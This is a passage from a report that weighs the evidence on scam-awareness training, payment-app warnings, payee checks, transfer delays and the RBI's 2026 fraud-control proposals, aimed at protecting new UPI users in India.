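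ShieldUp! players improved at spotting scams more than the other two groups. Right after the training, the players and the tips group were also more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts. Three weeks later, this suspicion had faded in both groups, but the players were still better at spotting scams. If these findings are right, the game improved people's ability to tell scams from genuine offers without making them overcautious in the long term, which the Kenyan tips failed to do.

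The evidence for this lasting benefit is weaker than it sounds. *Shield Up* (Mukherjee and G, 2025), a summary of the trial, reports that players improved more than both comparison groups and that the improvement "was maintained at follow-up". But the study's design chart shows that researchers contacted only the ShieldUp! and tips groups again after 21 days. Without follow-up scores from the dinosaur group, we can't tell how scores would have changed in people with no training. Participants were also taking much the same test for the third time, as the second version had new visuals but the same storylines. Familiarity alone could have raised their scores or made the genuine offers look less suspicious.

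The comparison with the tips group is still useful because both groups had equal practice with the test, but the tips were a weak alternative. The sheet of RBI advice recommended installing antivirus software, changing passwords regularly and using a virtual keyboard on public computers, none of which helps anyone recognise a fake job offer. The videos were more relevant, but the tips group also spent less time on its material than the players did.

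The size of the benefit is also unclear. Roy and colleagues call it "moderate" but give no number in the text, so readers can't properly compare it with other trials or calculate d′, the measure of discernment. They also asked how likely people were to continue with each scenario, which is closer to real behaviour, but their main findings cover only whether people identified the scenario correctly. The game and the test drew on the same kinds of scams and the same victims' stories, so players may have learned those particular scams, and the trial can't show whether they would do as well against a new one. As in most such studies, the outcome is a test score, which doesn't show whether anybody lost less money.

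### How much training people need

The Ugandan game and ShieldUp! each took less than 20 minutes. Two trials in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that this may be too short to change people's judgement lastingly. The trials taught people to recognise false news and rumours, so they provide only indirect evidence about scams, but they took place in communities where many people have little schooling and little internet experience.

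Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a single home visit of up to an hour during India's 2019 election. The participants were 1,224 adults in the city of Gaya who had their own phone and used WhatsApp. Interviewers showed them how to trace the origin of a photo and use a fact-checking website, went through four false stories, and left a leaflet of tips. The control group had a similar visit about plastic pollution.

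Immediately after the visit, more than 95% of people rejected two false stories that the interviewer had just debunked. Two weeks later, the researchers showed everyone 14 stories, 12 of them false. On average, trained people were no better at identifying the false ones than the control group. The study lost only 6% of its participants, so attrition is unlikely to explain this result. The effect of the training may have worn off in two weeks, or people may have remembered the answers to particular stories without learning how to check new ones.

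The test also left little room for improvement, because participants already identified about 10 of the 12 false stories. Training helped people who did not support the ruling party to spot false stories that favoured it, but made the party's supporters slightly worse at spotting them. Scam training shouldn't have this problem, because people feel no such loyalty to scammers.

The second trial trained people for much longer. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a course on health misinformation for 13-to-18-year-olds, run with a state agency. The trial covered 583 villages and 13,592 students. Students in the training villages had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with discussion, role-play and homework. In one exercise, they practised talking to a parent who had shared a false story at dinner. Students in the other villages took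 English classes, so that both groups put in similar effort.

In the weeks after the course, the trained students were better at telling true health stories from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations. Six of the eight stories were new to them. About four months after the course, the researchers phoned a random sample of 2,059 students and found a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The trained students were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories, which never came up in the course. At first they became slightly more suspicious of true stories, but the researchers found no clear sign of that in the later survey.

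Students judged stories better than the control group did, but were no better at explaining the biases they had studied. A quiz on the course material would therefore have missed the benefit, whereas a quiz on safety tips can suggest a benefit that isn't there. Parents improved too, by 0.27 standard deviations, perhaps because students took handouts and homework home. This could matter for families that share a phone, where a teenager often explains how it works.

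The six-hour course may have worked where the one-hour course didn't for reasons other than length. The trials also differed in age, subject and timing, and the longer course had trained teachers, classmates and a government certificate. Amar and colleagues found that students who attended only one class showed no benefit and that most benefits took three classes, but keener students probably went to more classes. They also cite earlier research in which inoculation training had no effect when researchers adapted it for people offline.

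The Ugandan result seems surprising by comparison, since 18 minutes apparently changed behaviour for months. The routine of hanging up and asking someone may be easier to learn because it is always the same, while judging a news story takes knowledge and care each time. Many players also repeated the game, and some received reminders. It is also possible that the Ugandan survey overstated the effect.

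### Phishing tests at work

Large employers have for years used practice-based training against phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The employer sends simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks gets an immediate lesson. These programmes allow a realistic test because employees are at work and don't know which emails are simulated.

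Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Across ten emails, an average of about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, as fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

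Poor attention explains much of this disappointing result. Only people who clicked received a lesson. More than half of the lessons ended within 10 seconds, and people completed 24% of them. The Ugandan game held people's attention much better, but its players had chosen to start a story, while the employees were trying to work.

Some of the lessons were web pages to read, and others asked questions. Employees who completed a question-and-answer lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than colleagues who were given the same kind of lesson but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues point out that if finishing were only a sign of carefulness, employees who completed a reading page should also have clicked less, and they didn't. But the interactive lessons took more effort to finish, so the people who finished them may have been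 the most careful.

The 1.7-point improvement, measured in clicks, is slightly larger than the 1.4-point fall in people who lost money to fraud in Uganda. But the two results should be judged differently. Attackers may need only one careless employee to get into a hospital's network, so cutting clicks from 14% to 12% leaves it almost as exposed as before. When criminals steal from individuals, each person who avoids a loss is better off, even if others still lose money.

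Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which trained people did worse than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up, emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training. This seems to contradict the findings from Uganda, where reminders alone did nothing. The difference may be because office workers already know what to do about a suspicious email and only need prompting, while many of the Ugandans had no routine for text messages to be reminded of.

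### How long the benefits last

Judging by quiz scores, people forget training quickly. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores rose after security training and returned to their old level within four or five months, and another in which the improvement disappeared after one month. In their own study, employees who had completed their yearly security course within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year, so the course either wore off within weeks or never worked.

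The Bihar course is the best evidence that the effects of training can last. Its effect fell from 0.32 to 0.26 standard deviations over about four months, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Each class also reviewed earlier material, so students had several refreshers before the course ended.

The Ugandan trial provides less evidence about how long the benefit lasts than its long follow-up suggests. Participants reported their losses over the previous six months, which, for someone who answered six months after the training, covers the entire period since they played the game. Most of the benefit could have come in the first few weeks, with little left by the time of the survey. The published results include no earlier measurement that would show whether the effect was shrinking.

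If the effects of training fade, short refresher sessions, or boosters, might restore them. Roy and colleagues leave open whether ShieldUp! players would need them. The closest thing to a test is the set of text messages in Uganda, which coincided with an increase in complaints among trained users. But complaints don't measure losses, and a reminder to report fraud could easily increase reporting without making anyone harder to fool.

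More training is not necessarily better, either. In the healthcare study, each extra reading-only lesson an employee completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking later. This may be because only people who kept clicking received repeated lessons, but the result doesn't support sending everyone the same page again. A booster would probably need new scams and choices. Researchers could test one cheaply by inviting a random half of trained users to play a short second game after three months, then comparing the two halves' losses over the next three months.

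## Warnings and payee checks at the moment of payment

People may have to remember their training for months before they need it. A warning in a payment app appears seconds before the money leaves, when the user can still cancel. The app may also have information the user lacks, such as whether other people have reported the receiving account.

### What an app can show

The table lists five kinds of display. Each relies on the app to detect something, the user to do something, or both.

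| Display | What the app must detect | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | Nothing, because it appears on every payment | Work out whether it applies to this payment |
| Risk-based warning | Signs that this payment could be a scam | Take it more seriously than the caller's story |
| Trust badge | Whether the recipient is verified, unknown or reported | Notice the colour and know what it means |
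| Blocking screen | Nothing, unless the app saves it for risky payments | Reread the details before dismissing it |
| Payee-name check | The registered name of the receiving account | Compare it with the person or company they mean to pay |

Some UPI apps also show a line stating that the amount "will be deducted". The line requires no fraud detection because it is true of every outgoing payment, and it corrects the mistake Meena's caller relies on.

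A badge is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. A scammer's new account has no reports against it, so the app can only accurately mark it as unknown, as it would a new vegetable seller's account.

### How payee-name checks work

In Britain, under a service called Confirmation of Payee, the payer types the recipient's name and the bank checks whether it matches the name on the account. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) explains that this helps against impostors who give their own bank details. A simpler version shows the registered name and leaves the comparison to the payer.

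If Meena's app shows that the "gas company" account belongs to a Suresh Yadav, the caller can't change that name, but he can still explain it away, for instance by saying that Suresh handles refunds. The British version has a similar weakness, because a victim who types the name the caller gives her will get a match, which could reassure her.

Name checks don't help against a seller who uses a real name and never sends the goods, or a QR code set to charge too much. They can also cause false alarms, since a small shop may take payments in its owner's name. It is hard to say how much fraud they prevent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports a material fall in British APP fraud, but other policies, including compulsory refunds, were in force at the same time.

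### The simulated UPI app

*To Pay or Not to Pay?* is the main study of warnings in UPI apps. Its 46 participants used Zoom to control a simulated phone on an interviewer's computer. Each faced five payment scenarios, drawn at random from five frauds and five genuine payments. In one scenario, a buyer for an old bicycle sent the participant a QR code for ₹3,000. The simulator randomly chose which warnings to show, if any.

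The success rates mentioned earlier (82.58% with warnings and 65.38% without, before rounding) are consistent with 147 correct decisions out of 178 and 34 out of 52. With so few decisions, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percentage points, and the range is probably wider because each person made several decisions. The score counts both refusing frauds and making genuine payments as correct, so general suspicion alone probably wouldn't raise it by 17 points. The warnings seem to have helped people tell frauds from genuine payments. But a red badge on a reported account practically gives the answer away, and a real app often won't have one to show.

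Participants thought aloud as they decided, and they tended to follow the same steps. They first looked for risk by asking whether the request made sense, whether the other person needed the information, and whether the screen matched the story. If something worried them, they asked whether they trusted the recipient, and those who did went ahead anyway. Nearly everyone (45 of 46) said trust mattered. Three paid even though they were worried and didn't trust the recipient, because they felt they needed the transaction.

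A generic warning mostly affects the first step, while a scammer exploits trust and need. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), a study of Indian university students, 4 of the 11 who faced time pressure from a job scammer paid, compared with none of the 26 who faced no time pressure. The sample is tiny, and scammers may put more pressure on people who already seem likely to pay. Trust can be even harder to overcome. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) describes people in romance scams who rejected warnings from their own families, so a pop-up from a bank is unlikely to stop them.

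Participants rated badges the most useful, at 8.26 out of 10. Blocking screens got 7.67, the "will be deducted" line 7.08 and a screen with no warning 4.78. These ratings are opinions, and the study was too small to measure which design worked best.

The participants were also far from typical first-time users. The researchers recruited them in 2022, largely through university mailing lists. Of the 46 participants, 38 were graduates, 35 worked in or had studied IT, and only 8 had used UPI for less than a year. The researchers argue that less experienced people would be easier to deceive, which seems right, but warnings might help them more or might help them less. Someone who doesn't know that entering a PIN sends money has the most to learn from the "will be deducted" line, but only if they can read it.

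### The British experiment

Akesson and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which nearly 9,000 British adults each responded to three payment requests in a mock banking app, one fraudulent and two genuine. The researchers rewarded people for telling them apart. The comparison group saw warnings like those British banks already used, so the experiment measures how much better a new design works than an ordinary warning. It can't show how much an ordinary warning helps.

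The researchers tried three changes, alone and together. The first added messages about how much money the user could lose and what other people do. The second added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. The third showed warnings mainly for payments the software classed as risky. The table shows the most useful comparisons.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudulent request | Paid the genuine requests |
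|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings and cancel buttons | 10% | about 43% |
| Risk-based warnings | No clear change | 65% |
| Risk-based warnings and cancel buttons | 4% | 50% |

The messages about losses cut fraudulent payments only from 22% to about 18%, and had no effect on a scam about overdue taxes. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people feared legal trouble more than losing money. If so, such messages would also be weak against the fake police in "digital arrest" scams.

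Cancel buttons alone mostly made people refuse more payments, both fraudulent and genuine. If a refused fraud counts as a hit and a refused genuine payment as a false alarm, d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, rose only from 0.95 to about 1.11. Adding risk-based warnings raised it to 1.75, a much larger improvement.

However, the software in this experiment never let a fraud through without a warning, which no bank's system achieves. In one variant it classified every payment correctly, and in the other its only mistakes were false alarms. Much of the improvement in discernment came from the software correctly flagging the fraudulent payments.

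The participants also knew that some requests might be fraudulent, and nobody was on the phone urging them to pay. This probably explains why they completed only 57% of genuine payments even with ordinary warnings. Participants aged 65 and over were 3 percentage points less likely than 18-to-24-year-olds to pay the fraudster, but 23 points less likely to pay a genuine request. Akesson and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the technology may be part of the reason. If so, many first-time users could react the same way.

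### Warnings on real payments

The best field evidence comes from Alipay, China's largest online payment platform. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, compared Alipay's existing warning with two new ones over two months. Alipay's software flagged risky payments, and each user saw one of the three warnings at random. About 4 million people saw the existing warning, 43,015 saw the first new one and 153,470 saw the second.

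The old warning was headed "Beware of Fraud" and listed several kinds of scam. In the first new version, Alipay told users that the payment was probably a fraud and that they would struggle to get the money back. The second began "You may be scammed", described one scam involving virtual goods, and advised users to check the order on the official platform before paying.

| For every 10,000 warnings | Old warning | Blunt warning | Scam-specific warning |
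|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases afterwards | 24 | 13 | 17 |
| Safe payments completed | 9,458 | 9,036 | 9,086 |

The new warnings reduced fraud cases by 46% and 29%. Wen and colleagues report larger improvements, of 62% and 46%, but these don't match their own case rates. They also give those rates without a unit, and only percentages fit their statistical tests. The fraud cases involved real victims and payments, so this is stronger evidence than any simulation.

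The blunt warning prevented 11 frauds per 10,000 warnings but also stopped about 420 safe payments, or 38 for every fraud prevented. The scam-specific warning stopped 53 safe payments for every fraud prevented. If a fraud costs ₹3,000 and an interrupted payment costs ₹100, the blunt warning costs about ₹3,800 for every ₹3,000 it saves. It is clearly worthwhile if most people whose safe payments were stopped checked and then paid ten minutes later, but the study didn't measure what they did next.

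In Hong Kong, banks warn customers when the recipient's details are marked "High Risk" in Scameter, a police database, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Expansion of Suspicious Account Alert for Automated Teller Machine transactions* (2024). Ma's *Scam alerts ignored by up to 30% of users* reports that banks sent 505,000 alerts between the launch in November 2023 and March 2024. Between 20% and 30% of users paid anyway, though an official said some of them might be fraudsters themselves.

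The alerts can't be credited with stopping 70% to 80% of these payments, because some people would have backed out anyway and there was no comparison group to show how many. The number of alerts also fell sharply. The Hong Kong government (2024) counted an average of 3,000 a day up to the end of June 2024, but the Monetary Authority counted just over 24,000 in the next three months, or about 260 a day, even though the scheme expanded in August. The reason is unclear, but scammers may have moved to accounts that nobody had reported yet, or the authorities may have changed how they counted.

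The Australian figures are even weaker evidence. Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that National Australia Bank customers abandoned about A$22.5 million in payments in one November. That month includes the Black Friday sales, so some of those customers surely just changed their minds about a purchase.

### False alarms and habituation

At least 94.6% of Alipay's old warnings appeared on safe payments, even though the software had flagged those payments as risky, so a user who ignored every warning would nearly always have been right. Fraud is so rare among ordinary payments that even good software will produce mostly false alarms.

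Repetition makes this worse through habituation: people stop noticing what they see often. Indians made 19.4 billion UPI payments in July 2025 (*To Pay or Not to Pay?*), or roughly 40 per user. Someone who saw a generic warning on each payment would see nearly 500 a year. In a British survey covered in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only 33% of adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

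In the British experiment, messages about losses worked when the fraud was the first payment but not when it was the third. Cancel buttons with risk-based warnings still worked when the fraud came third, cutting fraudulent payments from 18% to 1%. Participants made only three payments in one sitting, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts over many more payments. Participants also became more careful without any new design. With ordinary warnings, 27% paid the fraudster when the fraud came first, compared with 18% when it came third.

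Novelty may account for some of Alipay's improvement too, because many users had probably seen the old warning before. Alipay also overstated the risk in the blunt version, telling users that their payment was "highly likely to be deceptive" when at most about 5% of the flagged payments were frauds. People who repeatedly see this message on genuine payments have good reason to stop believing it.

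### Victims who ask the scammer

Wen and colleagues also interviewed 17 fraud victims aged 18 to 25, all with at least some university education. Nine had seen a warning while paying. Victims who dismissed warnings took them for general notices meant for other people, or for a fault in the app. Two asked the scammer why the warning had appeared.

CyberDefender's *Faster Payment System (FPS) High Risk Alert*, a Hong Kong guide, advises people who get an alert not to ask the payee about it, because scammers have excuses ready, such as a system test or a mistaken label. An instruction to "check with the recipient" could therefore do harm. The app would do better to prompt Meena to use a verification routine. She will find this easier if she has practised it, since reminder texts in Uganda did little for people without training. If the caller keeps her on the line, the bank may have to hold the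 payment until the call is over.

Warnings can also make it harder for victims to get their money back. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* reports that banks refused refunds to some British customers purely because they had ignored a warning. One victim lost almost £33,000 in 2019 after replying to a text that appeared between two genuine messages from the bank. If a warning helps a bank avoid paying refunds, the bank has a reason to show it on every payment, whether or not customers read it.

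### Users who can't read the warning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who could read the warnings easily. The Alipay warnings were short paragraphs with an icon, and the Indian study accepted only people proficient in English or Hindi. Even its well-educated participants complained about the "will be deducted" line, and one suggested moving it above the amount, where people would see it.

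Payee checks also depend on the user being able to read the name. A user who reads only Tamil may not recognise a name in English letters, and someone who can't read can't compare it with the name they expected. Colours and symbols help somewhat, but the user still has to learn that yellow means "unknown", not "safe". When a shopkeeper or nephew operates the app for the user, the warning may reach someone the scam caller hasn't persuaded. This could protect the user, as long as the helper knows what the payment is for.

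Spoken warnings are an obvious alternative. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a trial with about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform. It would compare general, personalised and spoken warnings with a 15-minute wait and with a block that users can lift by confirming the details. Gulesci (2024), in *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, registered a trial for Ireland's central bank with 3,000 people to compare generic tips, scam-specific tips and a mainly visual warning in a simulated app. Neither registry entry includes results.

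### Specific, rare and interactive warnings

Defenders of warnings reply that most of these failures come from bad design. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, in *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, favours warnings that target riskier payments and give the user a clear next step. *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*, by Middleton, Kopra and French, summarises the regulator's advice as wording tailored to the type of payment, extra steps when the risk is high, and fewer alerts overall.

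Interactive warnings have strong support, at least from simulations, where cancel buttons more than halved fraudulent payments. The buttons also prevented many genuine payments unless the app warned only about risky ones. Showing warnings less often did not clearly reduce fraud by itself, but it raised genuine payments by 8 points, which matters for new users who might otherwise give up on digital payments.

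There is less evidence that specific wording helps. Both of Alipay's new warnings worked better than the old one, but the version about a particular scam did no better than the blunt one, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Each new warning also changed the heading, icon and description of the consequences at once, so the trial can't show which change mattered.

The accuracy of a warning may matter more than its wording. In Hong Kong, where an alert means the police have linked the account to fraud, 70% to 80% of users stopped. On Alipay, where the software relied on broader signs of risk, only about 5% stopped after the old warning and 10% after the new ones. The two systems differ in many other ways, but people seem to respond when an alert is usually right.

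The best version in the British simulation cut fraudulent payments by 81%. On Alipay, the best new warning cut real fraud cases by 46% compared with the old one, so more than half of the people who would have lost money after the old warning still lost it.

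## Delays, spending limits and approval by a trusted person

When people see a payment warning, the scammer may still be on the phone with them. A delay gives them time to reconsider after the call. A spending limit caps the loss if they never realise what is happening, and trusted-person approval means that someone the scammer hasn't spoken to must also agree to the payment. All three could help a first-time user who can't yet tell a scam from a genuine request, but India's current plans would do little for people who send small sums through UPI.

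### How a delay works

Suppose Meena's caller persuades her to send ₹12,000. Under a scheme the Reserve Bank of India proposed in its April 2026 discussion paper, her bank would deduct the money from her balance but hold it for an hour. During that hour, Meena could cancel for any reason and get it all back. If she did nothing, the payment would go through.

The caller must now either keep Meena talking for an hour or hang up and risk that she thinks it over, mentions the refund to a neighbour or rings the gas company. The bank also has time to look at the payment and, if it seems out of character, explain why and ask her to confirm it. The money is still at her own bank, so the police don't need to trace it through mule accounts.

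The recipient's bank can also delay a payment by holding the money after it arrives, so the recipient can't spend it yet. This gives a second chance to someone a scammer has already persuaded to get past the first delay. The RBI considered both kinds of delay and suggested starting with the sender's bank because that would be easier to set up.

Customers may not be able to tell whether a call about a suspicious payment is really from their bank, because scammers also pretend to be banks. Singapore's large banks now send an app notification when they start a call to a customer, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Customers can use the notification to check that the call is genuine, but a newcomer would first have to learn that it exists.

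### The April 2026 proposals

The RBI's one-hour delay would have applied to transfers of ₹10,000 or more from individuals and small firms. Payments to merchants would have been exempt, because banks vet merchants in advance and payment networks usually let customers dispute a charge. Cheques and recurring payments would also have been exempt.

Customers could also have skipped the delay for an urgent payment or put a regular recipient, such as a landlord, on a list of approved payees (whitelisting). The RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to use these exceptions. The urgent-payment exception looks especially risky, since scammers nearly always say a payment is urgent. Whitelisting would be safer if the approval of a new payee took effect only the next day.

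The paper also proposed approval by a trusted person for transfers above ₹50,000. This would have been compulsory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, and optional for everyone else. Customers would have had to wait 24 hours to change their trusted person or leave the scheme. All customers would have been able to set spending limits, turn payment channels on and off, and block all digital payments at once with a "kill switch".

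Bankers broadly supported the proposed delay but expected to ask for a threshold of ₹25,000 or more, according to Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026). They said banks would need new systems to hold payments, much more data storage and a way to contact senders. One said that nobody makes money from UPI payments as it is. Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026) describes much the same position in May, after the deadline for comments.

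### Large and small losses

The RBI chose a threshold of ₹10,000 so that everyday payments would stay instant. Payments above that amount account for 98.5% of the value of reported fraud but only about 45% of the cases. The table applies those shares to the RBI's totals for 2025.

| Size of payment | Cases | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ₹10,000 | 15.4 lakh | ₹344 crore | about ₹2,200 |
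| Above ₹10,000 | 12.6 lakh | ₹22,587 crore | about ₹1.79 lakh |

The average large case is about 80 times the size of the average small one. These figures are rough because the RBI doesn't say which year its percentages describe, some complaints may involve no loss, and someone who made several small payments may have lost more than ₹10,000 in total. The Home Ministry's lower count of complaints would put the average small case at about ₹2,600. Either way, a delay that starts at ₹10,000 could save the country thousands of crores without helping anyone in the first row, which probably includes most of the poorest victims.

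Raising the threshold to ₹25,000, as the banks requested, would have made little difference to the national total by value. The RBI says payments above ₹50,000 make up nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud. Payments between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000 make up about 6.5%, or ₹1,490 crore, and the higher threshold would have exempted only some of these. It could still have affected many people. If payments between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000 average ₹20,000, there are about 7.5 lakh of them a year, more than a quarter of all reported cases.

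### How much money a delay could save

A simple formula gives the value saved:

Value saved = V × a × (1 − b) × c

V is the total value of reported fraud, and a is the share of it in payments large enough to trigger the delay. b is the share of this money that avoids the delay, for example because the victim whitelists the scammer or splits the payment into smaller ones. c is the share of the delayed money that victims or banks cancel and victims don't send later.

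For 2025, V × a is ₹22,587 crore. The values of b and c in this table are guesses, because nobody has tried the delay in India.

| Money that bypasses the delay (b) | Delayed money cancelled (c) | Value saved | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | ₹10,164 crore | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | ₹4,743 crore | 21% |
| 60% | 10% | ₹903 crore | 4% |

It is hard to estimate the effect of a delay from the results of payment warnings, since the share of people who stopped after a warning ranged from about 10% on Alipay to at least 70% in Hong Kong. A delay might work better than a warning because people have longer to think, or worse because they have to come back and cancel a payment they have already made.

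One banker told Rediff that the delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced fraud by only 20% to 30%. The middle row of the table shows roughly that reduction. If half of the money bypassed the delay, victims and banks would have to cancel about 41% of the rest to cut fraud by 20%.

Splitting payments is harder for large sums. The average large loss of ₹1.79 lakh would take 18 payments of just under ₹10,000, and each one is another chance for the victim to stop or the bank to notice. A loss of ₹18,000 would take only two. Banks could make splitting harder by adding up everything a customer sends to the same recipient in a day.

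The delay would also hold up genuine payments. Bankers told Rediff that UPI handles 800 to 850 million payments a day. If the delay applied to just 1% of them, about 8 million payments would wait every day, compared with roughly 3,500 reported frauds above ₹10,000, or more than 2,000 genuine payments for every fraud. A delayed payment still arrives, though, whereas a warning can put people off paying at all. On these assumptions, the middle row's savings would outweigh the inconvenience if each wait cost people less than about ₹16. Whitelisting would reduce the number of waits, so the delay could be worthwhile even if each one cost somewhat more.

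To protect people who lose ₹2,000, a bank would need to delay payments on some basis other than size. It could delay a customer's first payment to any person. This would inconvenience newcomers, who pay new people more often than anyone else, and small sellers who take payments in their own names.

### Singapore's cooling-off periods

Singapore uses this kind of trigger. According to the RBI's paper, banks there must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or makes a first transfer to a new payee. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments. The rules about devices and logins mostly protect against thieves who have taken over an account. The rule about new payees is more useful against APP fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. Victims did so in 81.8% of the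 scams reported in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

Reported scams have fallen considerably since 2024. The table shows the totals and three types of scam that moved in different directions.

| | 2024 to 2025 | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All scam cases | 51,501 to 37,308 (−27.6%) | 19,644 to 16,821 (−14.4%) |
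| All scam losses | S$1,112.4m to S$913.1m (−17.9%) | S$500.2m to S$410.6m (−17.9%) |
| Online shopping scam cases | 11,665 to 6,703 (−42.5%) | 3,240 to 3,865 (+19.3%) |
| Losses to business email fraud | S$88.5m to S$35.3m (−60.1%) | S$19.5m to S$57.3m (+193.1%) |
| Losses to fake officials | S$151.3m to S$242.9m (+60.5%) | S$132.9m to S$90.8m (−31.7%) |

These falls cannot be attributed to the delays. Some of the delays probably began too late, since the police's report on 2025, which includes figures up to February 2026, lists cooling periods for high-risk activities among the steps that banks "will" take. Singapore also took many other steps against scams. In 2025, phone companies blocked more than 260 million potential scam calls, and the police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines. Online platforms had to follow new anti-scam codes, and cases involving those platforms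 fell by 36.5%. At the end of the year, Singapore introduced caning for scammers.

The totals also depend heavily on a few types of scam. Online shopping scams accounted for 35% of the fall in cases in 2025 but less than 1% of the fall in losses. Business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying fake invoices, accounted for 27% of the fall in losses and then rose again. A delay designed for ordinary bank customers is unlikely to explain either change. Because cases fell faster than losses, the average loss per case rose from about S$21,600 to S$24,500.

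Early loss figures also tend to rise later, as they do in India. The Singapore police first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, 12.6% lower than a year before. In their 2026 report, they raised that figure to S$500.2 million, a fall of only 4.3%. If the figure for the first half of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about S$450 million, and the latest fall will shrink from 17.9% to about 10%.

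Criminals have found other ways to collect money. The Singapore Police Force describes a continuing trend of victims of fake-official scams depositing cash at machines or handing over cash and valuables in person. Singapore's new penalties for laundering scam proceeds specifically cover gold. A delay on bank transfers can't stop someone who withdraws their savings and gives the cash to a courier, so Singapore's banks have also made large withdrawals from high-balance accounts slower or more difficult. Still, a courier has to turn up in person and risks arrest, so scammers who use one lose some of the advantages of an instant transfer.

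The RBI's paper describes similar measures in two other countries but gives no before-and-after figures for them. In Sweden, the banks' association agreed in 2024 to add cooling-off periods and extra confirmation for new payees, with each bank choosing its own design. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Chinese trial that Li and Meng registered would test a 15-minute wait on real payments, which would provide the kind of evidence that India and Singapore lack.

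### The November 2026 draft

On 23 November 2026, the RBI published draft rules that leave most of the decisions to customers. The table compares them with the April proposals.

| | April proposals | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | One hour for transfers of ₹10,000 or more | Reportedly dropped |
| Trusted person | Compulsory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, above ₹50,000 | Voluntary for everyone, above an amount the customer chooses, but not for UPI |
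| Spending limits | Set by the customer | Set by the customer, with more detail |
| Emergency block | "Kill switch" | "Stop Switch" |
| New accounts | An open question whether digital payments should start switched off | Digital payments start switched off |

Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) says the RBI has dropped the mandatory delay, but attributes this to unnamed "reports" and gives no reason. MK's *RBI draft mandates 'Stop Switch' to curb payment fraud* says the RBI was acting on public feedback to its April paper. Bankers' worries about cost and slowing down UPI may have counted against the delay, although most bankers had supported it. The public can comment until 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would start on 1 July 2027.

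The Stop Switch would block all payments that the customer starts, new standing instructions and any attempt to register the account on a new UPI app. Money could still come in, and existing loan instalments would still go out. The switch would help someone who has lost a phone or realised that a scam is under way. It can't prevent the first payment in an APP fraud, because a victim who believes the caller has no reason to press it, but it could prevent later payments in scams that take money in stages.

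Customer-set limits apply even when the customer suspects nothing at the time of payment. Yadav explains in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts* that customers could cap each payment, the amount they send to one person in a day, or their total for the day. If Meena rarely spends more than ₹1,000 a day, she could set her daily total at ₹1,500. A scammer who fooled her completely would then get at most ₹1,500 that day. Of the measures in the draft, this is best suited to small losses, and it works for UPI.

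Meena can also raise the limit, though, and a patient caller could show her how. Banks could prevent this by letting customers lower a limit immediately but making them wait a day to raise it. The draft requires strong authentication to undo the Stop Switch or turn a payment channel back on, and MK reports that banks may add a cooling-off period. Authentication alone wouldn't help much, since a victim willing to enter her PIN for a scammer will probably prove her identity for him too.

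Most people never change their settings, so the defaults may matter more than the options. Under the draft, digital payments on a new account would stay off until the customer agreed to turn them on and the bank verified this. The bank would then set a transfer limit for the first 24 hours. New account holders include many first-time users, but a day is very little time to learn about scams. A low limit that rose over several months would suit them better. Bank staff may also turn on all digital payments when the customer opens the account, to save a second visit.

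The RBI's April paper raised the opposite concern, that switching off digital payments could make them harder to adopt. Someone who needs help to install a payment app may also need help to activate the account, and could end up depending more on the relative or shopkeeper who helps. The paper suggested letting customers use the controls at a branch or through an automated phone line as well as in an app. A phone line with spoken instructions would be especially useful to people who can't read.

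Yadav also reports that the draft exempts small finance banks, payments banks, regional rural banks and local area banks. These serve many poorer and rural customers, so a lasting exemption would leave out many of the people who most need protection. But the RBI may just be planning separate rules for them.

### Approval by a trusted person

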